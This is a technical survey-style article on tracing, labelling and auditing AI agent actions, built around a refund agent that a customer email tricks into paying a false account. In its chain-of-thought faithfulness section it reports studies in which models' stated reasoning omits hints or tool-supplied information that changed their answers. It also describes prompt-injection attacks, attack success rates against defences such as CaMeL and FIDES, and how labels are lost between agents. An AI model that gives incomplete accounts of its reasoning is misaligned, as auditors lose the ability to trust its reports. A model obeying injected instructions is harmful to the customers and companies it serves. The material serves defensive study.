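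Wang and colleagues want each link in the graph to be labelled with its origin. An instrumented link comes from the software that runs the agent, such as a record that a model call used a file. An inferred link is a later judgement by a person or a model, for example that the file changed the answer. A declared link comes from the agent itself, such as a citation or a stated reason. Declared links are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or leave out one that it did.

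Even very detailed logging cannot reveal influence or support. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recording each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a fixed procedure for judging evidence.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The survey covers 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, changes in outside systems and any later repair.

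The AgentDojo benchmark records tool calls and checks whether an attack succeeded, but it doesn't label which evidence supports which claim. A defence can therefore get a perfect score even if it records the wrong source for the attack.

Wang and colleagues describe four measures that could fill part of the gap. Two of them are trace completeness, the share of a run's real steps and links that the record contains, and dependency coverage, the share of real influences that it contains, which researchers could test by changing one input at a time. None of the measures has an agreed definition yet. The accuracy of links is especially hard to score because people can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. For example, one reviewer might count the order record as an influence on the payment to account B because the model read it, while another might leave it out because the agent would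 have paid account B anyway.

The finding applies only to the benchmarks the survey found. Wang and colleagues started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark. No independent person checked their ratings, but they rated generously, giving each of their six groups of benchmarks the best rating that any member earned. Even so, no group received the top rating for provenance links or recovery after a failure.

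### Missing tools and old memories

A provenance graph contains only the steps that software reports. The TrueFoundry article explains that a gateway can record the traffic that passes through it, but not planning, retrieval or tools that run elsewhere in the application. Suppose the retailer's developers put the decorator on `issue_refund` but forget the payment provider's `reverse_charge` tool. Refunds made through that tool would be missing from the graph, and nothing in the graph would show that they were missing.

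Besides decorators, Souza and colleagues' architecture has adapters that watch databases, files and message queues without any change to the application's code. An adapter on the payments database could record a refund from `reverse_charge`, but not the prompt that led to it. The retailer could also check its bank statement for refunds missing from the graph, which would have gone through a route that nobody recorded.

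Many agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, and the source of a note can be lost between runs. In March, a refund agent might read a false email and save the note "this customer receives refunds on account B". When the customer returns another order in October, the agent retrieves the note and pays account B. If the agent saved the note without its source, a graph of the October run would end at the note, and an investigator would have no way to trace the payment back to the March email.

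To avoid this, the software has to store each note's source, its date and how the agent arrived at it when the agent writes the note, and then record any later changes. How the agent arrived at a note matters because "the customer asked for account B" and "the customer probably prefers account B" deserve different amounts of trust. The retailer could also use these links to trace the false email forward to every refund that relied on the note.

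Current memory systems offer only part of this. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them and found at least partial support for tracing how notes enter memory and are retrieved from it. None fully handled conflicting notes or fully checked notes against evidence. Some security tools do better on these points by monitoring the memory from outside, but the information they gather about a note does not last beyond the session.

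### Storage and delay

*PROV-AGENT* gives no figures for storage or delay, so a company would have to measure both on its own agents. Recording every prompt in full can take much more storage than the conversation itself, because an application usually sends the model the whole conversation with every call. If each of ten calls adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 20,000 tokens, but the ten prompts together have 110,000. The retailer can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and having each prompt's record point to the messages it contains. PROV-AGENT allows pointers to data stored elsewhere.

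Recording a run in smaller pieces also causes problems. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording a separate event for each message because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect.

How much recording delays an agent depends on whether the agent waits for each record to reach the database. In the Oak Ridge architecture, a task puts its records in a memory buffer and continues working while the software sends them on in batches. Even a brief wait would add up over many short tasks, such as the chemistry calculation in one sample record, which took about 57 milliseconds. The same wait would add little to a model call that takes several seconds.

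A crash can destroy the records still in a buffer, possibly including those of a payment that somebody will later need to investigate. The retailer could permanently save the refund call and its approval before any money moves, and send less important records in batches. LEANGUARD similarly records each allowed call before the tool runs.

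## Using the origin of data to allow or block actions

An investigator can find out from the provenance graph of the refund run where account B came from, but only after the money has gone. Software can also check the account's origin before the payment. It labels each value that the agent's tools read, passes the label on to anything computed from that value, and checks the labels in a proposed call before the tool runs. Security researchers developed this technique, called information-flow control, for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

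### Labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label records how far the company trusts a value's source. In the simplest version it has two settings: trusted, for data that no outsider could have written, and untrusted, for everything else. A confidentiality label records who may read the value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the labels of two values like this:

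```
z is computed from x and y

integrity(z) = trusted      if x and y are both trusted
               untrusted    otherwise
readers(z)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose that the customer, support staff and finance staff may read an order record, but only support and security staff may read a note about suspected fraud. Only support staff may then read a summary that draws on both. Derived data is always at least as restricted as each of its inputs. The same rule applies to trust, so a model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

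Two policies use these labels. The first allows a tool call that changes something only if both the decision to make the call and its arguments are based on trusted data. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The second policy cannot prevent a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal.

### The refund without an account rule

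Now suppose that nobody at the retailer has written the rule about the paying account. An employee asks the agent to refund order 1042 and attaches the customer's email. The values in the run have these labels:

| Value | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | Employee's request | Trusted |
| 800 euros | Order record | Trusted |
| Account A | Order record | Trusted |
| Account B | Customer's email | Untrusted |

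The integrity policy treats the two possible payments differently:

```
issue_refund(order=1042, amount=800, account=B)   → stopped: untrusted account
issue_refund(order=1042, amount=800, account=A)   → passes the label check
```

The retailer could also hold the payment to account B and ask an employee to confirm it, which would help a customer who really has changed banks. The payment to account A still needs a manager's approval because of its size.

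One general policy like this also covers supplier payments and any other tool without its own account rule. But it checks only where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If the agent confuses two orders and proposes account C from another customer's record, the policy allows the payment. A gate that compares the proposed account with the account that paid for the order would block it.

It also matters that an employee made the request. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the two best-known designs, CaMeL and FIDES, assume that the user is trusted. If customers write to the agent directly and the software treats their messages as the user's request, it will label account B as trusted. To prevent this, the retailer would have to label those messages as outside data and trust only its own standing instructions.

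### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

CaMeL is a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it has no tools. For the refund, the plan might be:

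```
order   = look_up_order(1042)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account does the customer name?", email)
issue_refund(order=1042, amount=order.total, account=account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores each result with a record of where it came from and who may read it, and copies these records to any value computed from the result. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call and the records and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy that accepts only accounts from the order system would deny the call in the last line, because `account` came from the email.

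If the email also contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the privileged model never receives it, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan. The quarantined model might still return a false account number. Only the policy can then stop the payment, because the rest of CaMeL protects the sequence of steps but not the values in them.

The drawback is that the plan must exist before the agent reads anything. It can contain branches, and the email can determine which branch runs, but the agent cannot respond to a situation the plan does not cover. If the customer writes that the parcel contained someone else's coat, the plan above has no step for getting the coat back.

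CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it. If the tenth step is a refund that needs an approval that the plan doesn't include, the agent completes nine steps and then stops. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and checks the paths against rules such as "an approval comes before every refund" before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. The mapping simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

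### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. The software maintains a label for the whole conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name:

```
order 1042:   total 800, paid from account A
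email:        #email_body_1
```

The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its content, or have a quarantined model extract information from it into a new variable with the same label. If the model opens the variable, the email's text enters the conversation, which becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks later payments, even to account A.

FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer. For example, the quarantined model may answer only yes or no to the question "Does the customer want a refund?" A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, so a company might still allow the agent to act after reading it. However, a false "yes" could start a refund that nobody requested. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their benchmark tests.

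The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that the agent does not pass secret data directly to anywhere unauthorised people can see it. The guarantee does not cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails a courier only when a confidential fraud check finds nothing, the courier learns the result when the email arrives. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing all such inferences would block too much legitimate work.

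The exact policy determines whether an agent can pay a false account. The policies in the benchmark tests did not check the tools' arguments, so an agent might have been able to pay an account hidden in a variable. To stop the payment to account B, the retailer has to require a trusted account as well as a trusted decision to pay.

### The cost in completed tasks

After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the AgentDojo benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. With label checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could open a variable and continue. The checks therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables mainly helped the agent keep working when the checks were on.

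| Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both enforce the policies (the last two rows). FIDES scored 34 points lower than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

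Some of the loss was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The test also favoured the defence, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

CaMeL showed a similar pattern in Xiong and colleagues' comparison of defences. Almost no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but GPT-4o mini completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. This loss may be smaller with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models with an extended version of CaMeL and found that more capable models tended to lose less.

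*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of label checks separately. Its system writes a full plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and checks the labels throughout the plan before any step runs. The paper's opening example is similar to the refund case. An invoice contains an attacker's account, so the plan to pay it is correct but the money goes to the attacker. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, switching on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs before they started.

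In return, the number of successful attacks fell from 4 out of 949 to none. The reduction was small because the attack text in this test asks for extra tool calls, which a fixed plan already prevents. The test therefore does not show how many false accounts the label checks would catch. SPA also rejects a call if any argument falls below the tool's required trust level. Girrens and Wang suggest setting the requirement separately for each argument, so that a refund could require a trusted account but still quote the customer's email as the reason.

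### When one label spreads to everything

These losses occur mainly because software cannot observe which part of a prompt a model's answer came from. If the model reads the email and the order record together and then writes "account A", it is safest to assume that the answer inherits the restrictions of both. After a few steps, nearly everything the agent writes is labeled untrusted, and few people are allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

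In the refund case, untrusted data can block the payment even without a model. Suppose the order number comes from the email instead of from an employee. The lookup then has an untrusted argument, so under FIDES's rule its result, including account A, is also untrusted, and the agent cannot pay anyone. This restriction is reasonable because the email could name another customer's order. The retailer could have ordinary code confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and then mark the number as trusted.

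Security researchers call this step endorsement, in which an authorised person or system accepts untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The equivalent for confidential data is declassification, such as telling a customer that a refund is on hold without showing her the fraud note. A wrong judgement in either case weakens the protection.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected the answer. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares such a system, NeuroTaint, with a FIDES-style tracker on a benchmark that the same researchers built. In 140 cases where no data had passed from the source to the sensitive action, the FIDES-style tracker flagged 94 and NeuroTaint flagged 1. But in 14 other harmless cases, with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 and the FIDES-style tracker flagged 9. A company's emails and records about the same order overlap in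 much the same way.

An estimate can also miss a real influence, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Costa and colleagues describe a more careful method that identifies the messages that matter and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer can carry only their labels. This requires extra model calls, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) already describes existing methods as too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

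A company can also let an agent keep working under restrictions after it reads untrusted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), such a sub-agent keeps its tools, unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, but its label limits which calls it can make. For example, after reading an untrusted email, it could still look up an order but not issue a refund.

### Endorsing data or approving actions

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair to label checks, because a company would rarely let an unprotected agent make payments without a person approving each one. They therefore counted the approvals that agents needed on completed AgentDojo tasks. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the labels and policies and can take them into account when planning.

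| Agent, using o3-mini | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, person approves every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

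PRUDENTIA can prompt a person to endorse a text before the agent opens it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The researchers assume that people approve legitimate requests and reject malicious ones, but they acknowledge that people who see many requests start approving them without reading them.

A careless endorsement can also do more damage than a careless approval, because an endorsement covers everything in the text. An employee who endorses the refund email because the complaint is genuine also marks account B as trusted. It would be safer to ask her only about the account and tell her that its number appears nowhere except in the customer's email.

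### Labels that get lost between agents and over time

Labels protect a payment only if they stay with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment agent a sentence that includes text from the email. The payment agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request and therefore trusts it. Both agents follow CaMeL's rules, but the label showing that the text came from the email is lost when the sentence passes between them.

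Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a benchmark with several agents and no data policies, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is small, but the researchers also constructed an attack that succeeded even though every agent used CaMeL.

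Time can have the same effect, as with the note from March that led an agent to pay account B in October. SPA saves the label with each result and restores it when the agent uses the result again, so the March note would still be untrusted in October. When the agent makes later plans, it sees only a description of the saved data, so an instruction in an old email cannot change them.

### False data with a trusted label

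A value with a trusted label can still be false. An employee may type the wrong account into the order system, or a real supplier may send a false invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature could justify a less restrictive label, but warns that the signature proves only where the data came from. The system built by Kolluri and colleagues is not designed to defend against malicious instructions in trusted sources, or against errors that the model makes without any attack.

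False data can also gain a trusted label when software copies it from one place to another. If software extracts "account B paid for order 1042" from an email, stores it in the knowledge graph and labels everything in the graph as trusted, the check allows the payment to account B. The extracted fact should keep the email's label.

The retailer needs to label each field of a record separately, and it needs to know who can write to each one. An order record, for example, may contain the paying account, which comes from the payment system, and a delivery note written by the customer. If the retailer labels the whole record as trusted, an instruction in the note reaches the agent with a trusted label. Labelling the whole record as untrusted would prevent the agent from paying account A.

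Costa and colleagues added labels through small wrapper programs around the tools, so nobody had to label the stored data by hand. But they had to infer some labels. For example, they assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were permitted to read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. They also mention that a company could raise a document's label to trusted after a classifier finds no injected instruction in it. If the classifier misses one, the policy will treat the attacker's text as trusted.

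## Explaining and auditing decisions from the record

Suppose the retailer's gate stops the refund to account B, and the customer asks why she hasn't received her money. The retailer could give her the rule that stopped the payment, the recorded chain of data and steps, or the agent's own reasons. People call all three an explanation, but they are not equally reliable.

### Three explanations of one refund

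| Explanation | In the refund case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Refunds go only to the account that paid. The call named account B, but account A paid. | The gate, using the rule and the order record |
| The recorded chain | The model read the email and the order record, then proposed a refund to account B. The gate rejected it. | The software that runs the agent |
| The model's account | "The customer has closed account A, so I used account B." | Text from the language model |

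The customer needs the first explanation. It is exact, because the same gate would have passed a call that named account A, but it doesn't cover why the agent chose account B. An engineer can see from the recorded chain that the email was in the prompt, but not that the email caused the choice. Only the model's own explanation directly gives a reason for the choice, and that reason may be false. For example, the email might not mention a closed account.

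If the retailer had no gate and the payment went out, the first explanation would not exist, because nothing would have compared the payment with a rule. A reviewer could compare them afterwards, but that would be a new judgement, not the reason the payment went through.

Auditors also ask different questions about the same action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 audit questions about which policy was behind an action, where a parameter came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. Because companies often reach the acting model only through a provider's interface and cannot inspect it, the paper uses small open models to rank the parts of the history that are relevant to each question. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove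 what influenced the larger acting model.

### What a model's stated reasons leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can store that text. To test whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Across models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 39.7% to 89.9% of changed answers. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A retailer that stores only the agent's replies would therefore lose most of these acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up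 to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The hints in that test were part of the question, but an agent usually reads an email through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored it if the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

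Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. For seven models, the instruction narrowed a related gap in how often they followed a preference without saying so, but for four it widened the gap. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about information in the user's message. These tests concerned opinions, not payments, and another language model judged the reasoning. A second judge gave higher rates of disclosure but found the same overall pattern.

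Some evidence favours stated reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models. However, Young cites *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) as evidence that the problem also occurs without planted hints. Stored reasoning can give an investigator a useful lead, for example if the model writes that it trusted the email. If the reasoning doesn't mention the email, the investigator still can't rule out that it influenced the decision.

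### Explaining a broken rule in plain language

A SHACL validation report identifies the data and the constraint that failed, but a refund clerk may not understand it. Publio and Labra Gayo (2025), in *xpSHACL*, present a system that translates these reports. Software first builds a justification tree, which for a simple approval rule might contain:

```
premise       a large refund needs at least 1 approvedBy link
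observation   refund77 has 0 approvedBy links
inference     0 is less than 1, so refund77 breaks the rule
```

The system then collects related facts and any comments that the rule's writer left. A language model turns all this into a few sentences and suggests corrections. This is safer than asking an agent to explain itself because the model is explaining a result that ordinary software has already reached, though it can still word that result badly.

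To save time, xpSHACL stores each explanation and reuses it for violations of the same type. In a test on public ontologies, it found stored text for 2,289 of 2,301 lookups and generated only 12 explanations. It treats violations as the same type if they share the kind of constraint, the property and the kind of violation, even if the rule or record differs. If the retailer required a manager's approval for both refunds and supplier payments, a clerk whose refund was rejected might get an explanation about supplier payments. The paper's sample explanation names a specific class that lacks a label, so it would be wrong for any other class.

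Publio and Labra Gayo inspected a sample of explanations themselves and found them clear and accurate, but they have not yet tested the system with users. For a handful of rules, the retailer could write one sentence for each and have the gate fill in the account or the amount.

### Tracing and rerunning a bad decision

Suppose the payment to account B did go out. A reviewer can work backwards from the bad result, following a procedure that *CodeTracer* (2026) describes for coding agents. She finds the step that directly produced the error, then looks for the earlier decision that led to it. She stops when the earlier steps contain no error or when the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. In the refund run, the model read a correct order record, so the agent's first error was to take the false account from the email.

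She then works forwards from that error to find what else needs correcting, such as a saved note about account B. Tracing forwards also reveals errors that did no harm. If the agent had first proposed account C and then corrected itself, the proposal would be a mistake but not the cause of the loss.

The third method is to run the agent again from different points in the recorded run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, turned this into a measurement. They restore the state after step *t*, let the agent continue many times and calculate how often it succeeds:

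```
V(t)    = share of reruns from step t that succeed
drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)
```

Suppose the retailer's agent pays the right account in 9 of 10 reruns that start before it reads the email, but in only 2 of 10 that start just after. The success rate falls by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so most of the damage happened when the agent read the email. This shows where the damage happened but not who is to blame, because reading the email was part of the agent's job.

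Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 reruns per failed run, although a reviewer checking one suspicious step would need far fewer. They could exactly reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried to reproduce, even though these were software tasks in isolated containers. A company could probably reproduce a smaller share, since its orders, prices and customer records keep changing.

### How often people and models find the faulty step

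Reading these records takes time. Human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial agent. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so a language model marked suspicious passages before people checked them.

People don't always agree on where a run went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each looked for the critical step in 110 failed coding runs. In 24 of them, no two annotators chose the same step, and the benchmark excludes those runs. Other projects report better agreement, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the critical step in *CodeTracer* and between 0.78 and 0.94 for various labels in *Failure as a Process* (2026). In *Failure as a Process*, however, both annotators started from the same draft by a language model,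 which may have made their answers more similar.

Language models were at first poor at identifying which agent and step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%. By June 2026, *FALAT*, which traces how steps depend on one another, reached 46.0% on automatically generated systems and 29.1% on hand-built ones.

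*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figures. The system works out which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one example, an agent called WebSurfer retrieves a correct table of films at step 12. A second agent, Assistant, overlooks a film in the table at step 16, which leads to a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. The table below gives the range of results across three current models on Who&When.

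| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question to the model | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

DeFA is much better than a direct question at identifying the exact step where an error occurred. The advantage is small for a reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, and with one of the three models, the direct question came within three steps of the error more often than DeFA did. On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 76.3% to 80.3% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direct question, but researchers had planted the errors in that benchmark. Several of the DeFA researchers work at Alibaba Cloud.

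These scores all measure agreement with labels, and a label may not mark the cause of a failure. Shen and colleagues compared labels with the results of rerunning 47 failed coding runs. Four OpenAI models gave 188 answers, of which only 7 were the step where the chance of success fell most. For 66% of the steps the models picked, the chance of success did not fall. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator found the decisive step in 2 of 30 failed runs.

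Part of the problem is that many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps. In simulated repeats, the researchers' method found the exact step only 28% of the time. The study covered two related agents that repair software, so the figures may not apply to short tasks such as refunds. Still, a model's judgment about where a run failed is best treated as a suggestion, especially if an employee could be blamed for the step.

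### Asking the record questions in ordinary language

A reviewer who can't write database queries can ask an agent to search the record. In the query agent that Souza and colleagues built at Oak Ridge, the model receives the names and types of the fields, a few sample values, and guidelines such as which field to use for start times, instead of the whole record. The screen shows the model's query along with the answer, so someone who can read queries can check the query.

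The researchers tested the agent on 20 questions, using models including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4. Two language models scored the agent's queries from 0 to 1 by comparing them with human-written ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.06 with only basic instructions and 0.97 with the full set of examples, field descriptions and guidelines. The guidelines made a particularly large difference, which suggests that a company should document how its records work before buying a stronger model.

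In a live test on a chemistry calculation, the agent answered eight of ten questions correctly or partly correctly. When a scientist asked for the number of atoms in the original molecule, it also counted the atoms in every fragment and answered 81 instead of 9. An agent could make a similar error when an auditor asks for the total refunded on one order.

The agent was also not built to trace long paths through stored graphs, which Souza and colleagues leave for future work. A reviewer needs such a trace to follow a payment back through several runs to an old email. For these cases, a developer could write and test a fixed query once, and the agent would only have to fill in the payment number.

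### Making later changes visible

A record is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. Companies can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

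```
h1 = hash(record 1)         the email arrives
h2 = hash(record 2 + h1)    the agent proposes account B
h3 = hash(record 3 + h2)    the application pays account B
```

If an employee later changes record 2 so that the agent appears to have proposed account A, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprint will find that it doesn't match the stored `h2`. The employee could replace `h2` too, but then `h3` would be wrong.

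Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the chain alone can't rule out tampering. The logging service can also sign each fingerprint with a secret key, and auditors can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret key can't forge these signatures, but an administrator with both edit access and the key still can.

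An outside time stamp can expose tampering even by the administrator. The retailer might, for example, send its latest fingerprint every hour to an independent service, which signs it together with the time and returns it. RFC 3161 is a widely used internet standard for this exchange. The service receives only the fingerprint, not the customer's data. If the administrator later rewrites the log, the new chain won't contain the fingerprint that the service signed. The same check reveals whether someone has deleted the most recent records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Changes made before the next time stamp can still go unnoticed, so the retailer might request one immediately after every large payment.

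These methods protect the record once the software has written it. They can't reveal a refund that the software never logged, or correct an approval that it logged before the manager had decided. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats the integrity of evidence as only one of five conditions for a sound audit. The others are that auditors can recover the actions, cover the whole life of the system, check behaviour against policy and identify who or what was responsible. Few of the agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed have any reported protection against tampering.

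### What the EU AI Act requires

Four articles of the EU AI Act set duties on logs and explanations, but only for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
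| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |
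| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it significantly affects |

The right in Article 86 covers decisions based on AI systems for most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Customer refunds are not on that list, so the retailer's agent would almost certainly fall outside all four articles. An agent that the retailer used to rank job applicants would probably fall within them.

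These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three, so companies should check its date separately. The article will probably have little practical effect before the Annex III rules begin.

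An ordinary log could satisfy Article 12 if it records the relevant events, since the Act does not require an ontology, a provenance graph or a hash chain. To explain a decision under Article 86, the deployer could give the rule and the facts behind it and describe what the AI system contributed. Relying on the model's own account instead would be risky, because a model's stated reasoning often omits factors that influenced its output.

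Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. European standards bodies have drafted prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both drafts are separate from OpenTelemetry's conventions for traces. Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

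### Full records and data protection

The complete prompt is the most useful record for an investigator but also the most intrusive, because it may contain the customer's email, her account numbers and perhaps a remark about her health. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period doesn't override these limits, because it doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

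The retailer could keep the rule, the decision, the approval and the fingerprints for years, but delete the full prompts after a few months unless someone disputes a payment. It could also restrict who may open the prompts and log each time someone does.

Deleting a record from a hash chain makes its fingerprint impossible to check, so the retailer can store the email outside the chain and put only the email's fingerprint in the chain. It should add a long random value to the email before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could discover a short piece of data, such as an account number, by calculating the fingerprints of guesses until one matched. The retailer can then delete the email and the random value, and the rest of the chain remains valid.

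After that, nobody can rerun the refund or check where account B came from. The retailer therefore has to choose a deletion date late enough for most disputes to have been raised. The right date for a refund agent may be far too early for an agent that ranks job applicants.

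## Building, maintaining and deploying these controls in companies

The retailer's refund gate compares two account numbers, which takes one line of code. For that line to be useful, people in finance, customer service and IT have to agree on what a refund is, connect the order records to the payment system and decide who may change the rule. They then have to keep all of this correct as the business changes. Data platforms now include tools for part of this work, but several use one product to describe the business to an agent and another to block the agent's actions.

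### Agreeing on what a refund is

Suppose finance counts store credit as a refund because it reduces revenue, while customer service does not, because no money leaves the company. If an agent proposes a store credit of 800 euros, the two departments will disagree about whether a manager has to approve it.

In an article on the Databricks data platform, Thoughtworks lists what a company should settle for each important measure. The list includes the formula, the owner, the system of record, the period in which the definition applies and any exceptions. The retailer's entry might read:

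```
term         Refund
meaning      money returned to the account that paid
excludes     store credit, replacement goods
source       payment system
owner        head of accounting
valid from   2026-01-01
```

Two departments sometimes need different definitions of the same term. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, gives the example of net revenue. Finance uses it to mean recognised revenue after refunds and discounts, while sales uses it to mean bookings net of discounts at signing. Snowflake's Business Ontology, a product in private preview, stores both definitions under separate names, and an agent that finds both can ask the user which one they mean. The retailer's approval rule has to state whether it covers store credit, because a gate has no way to check with the user.

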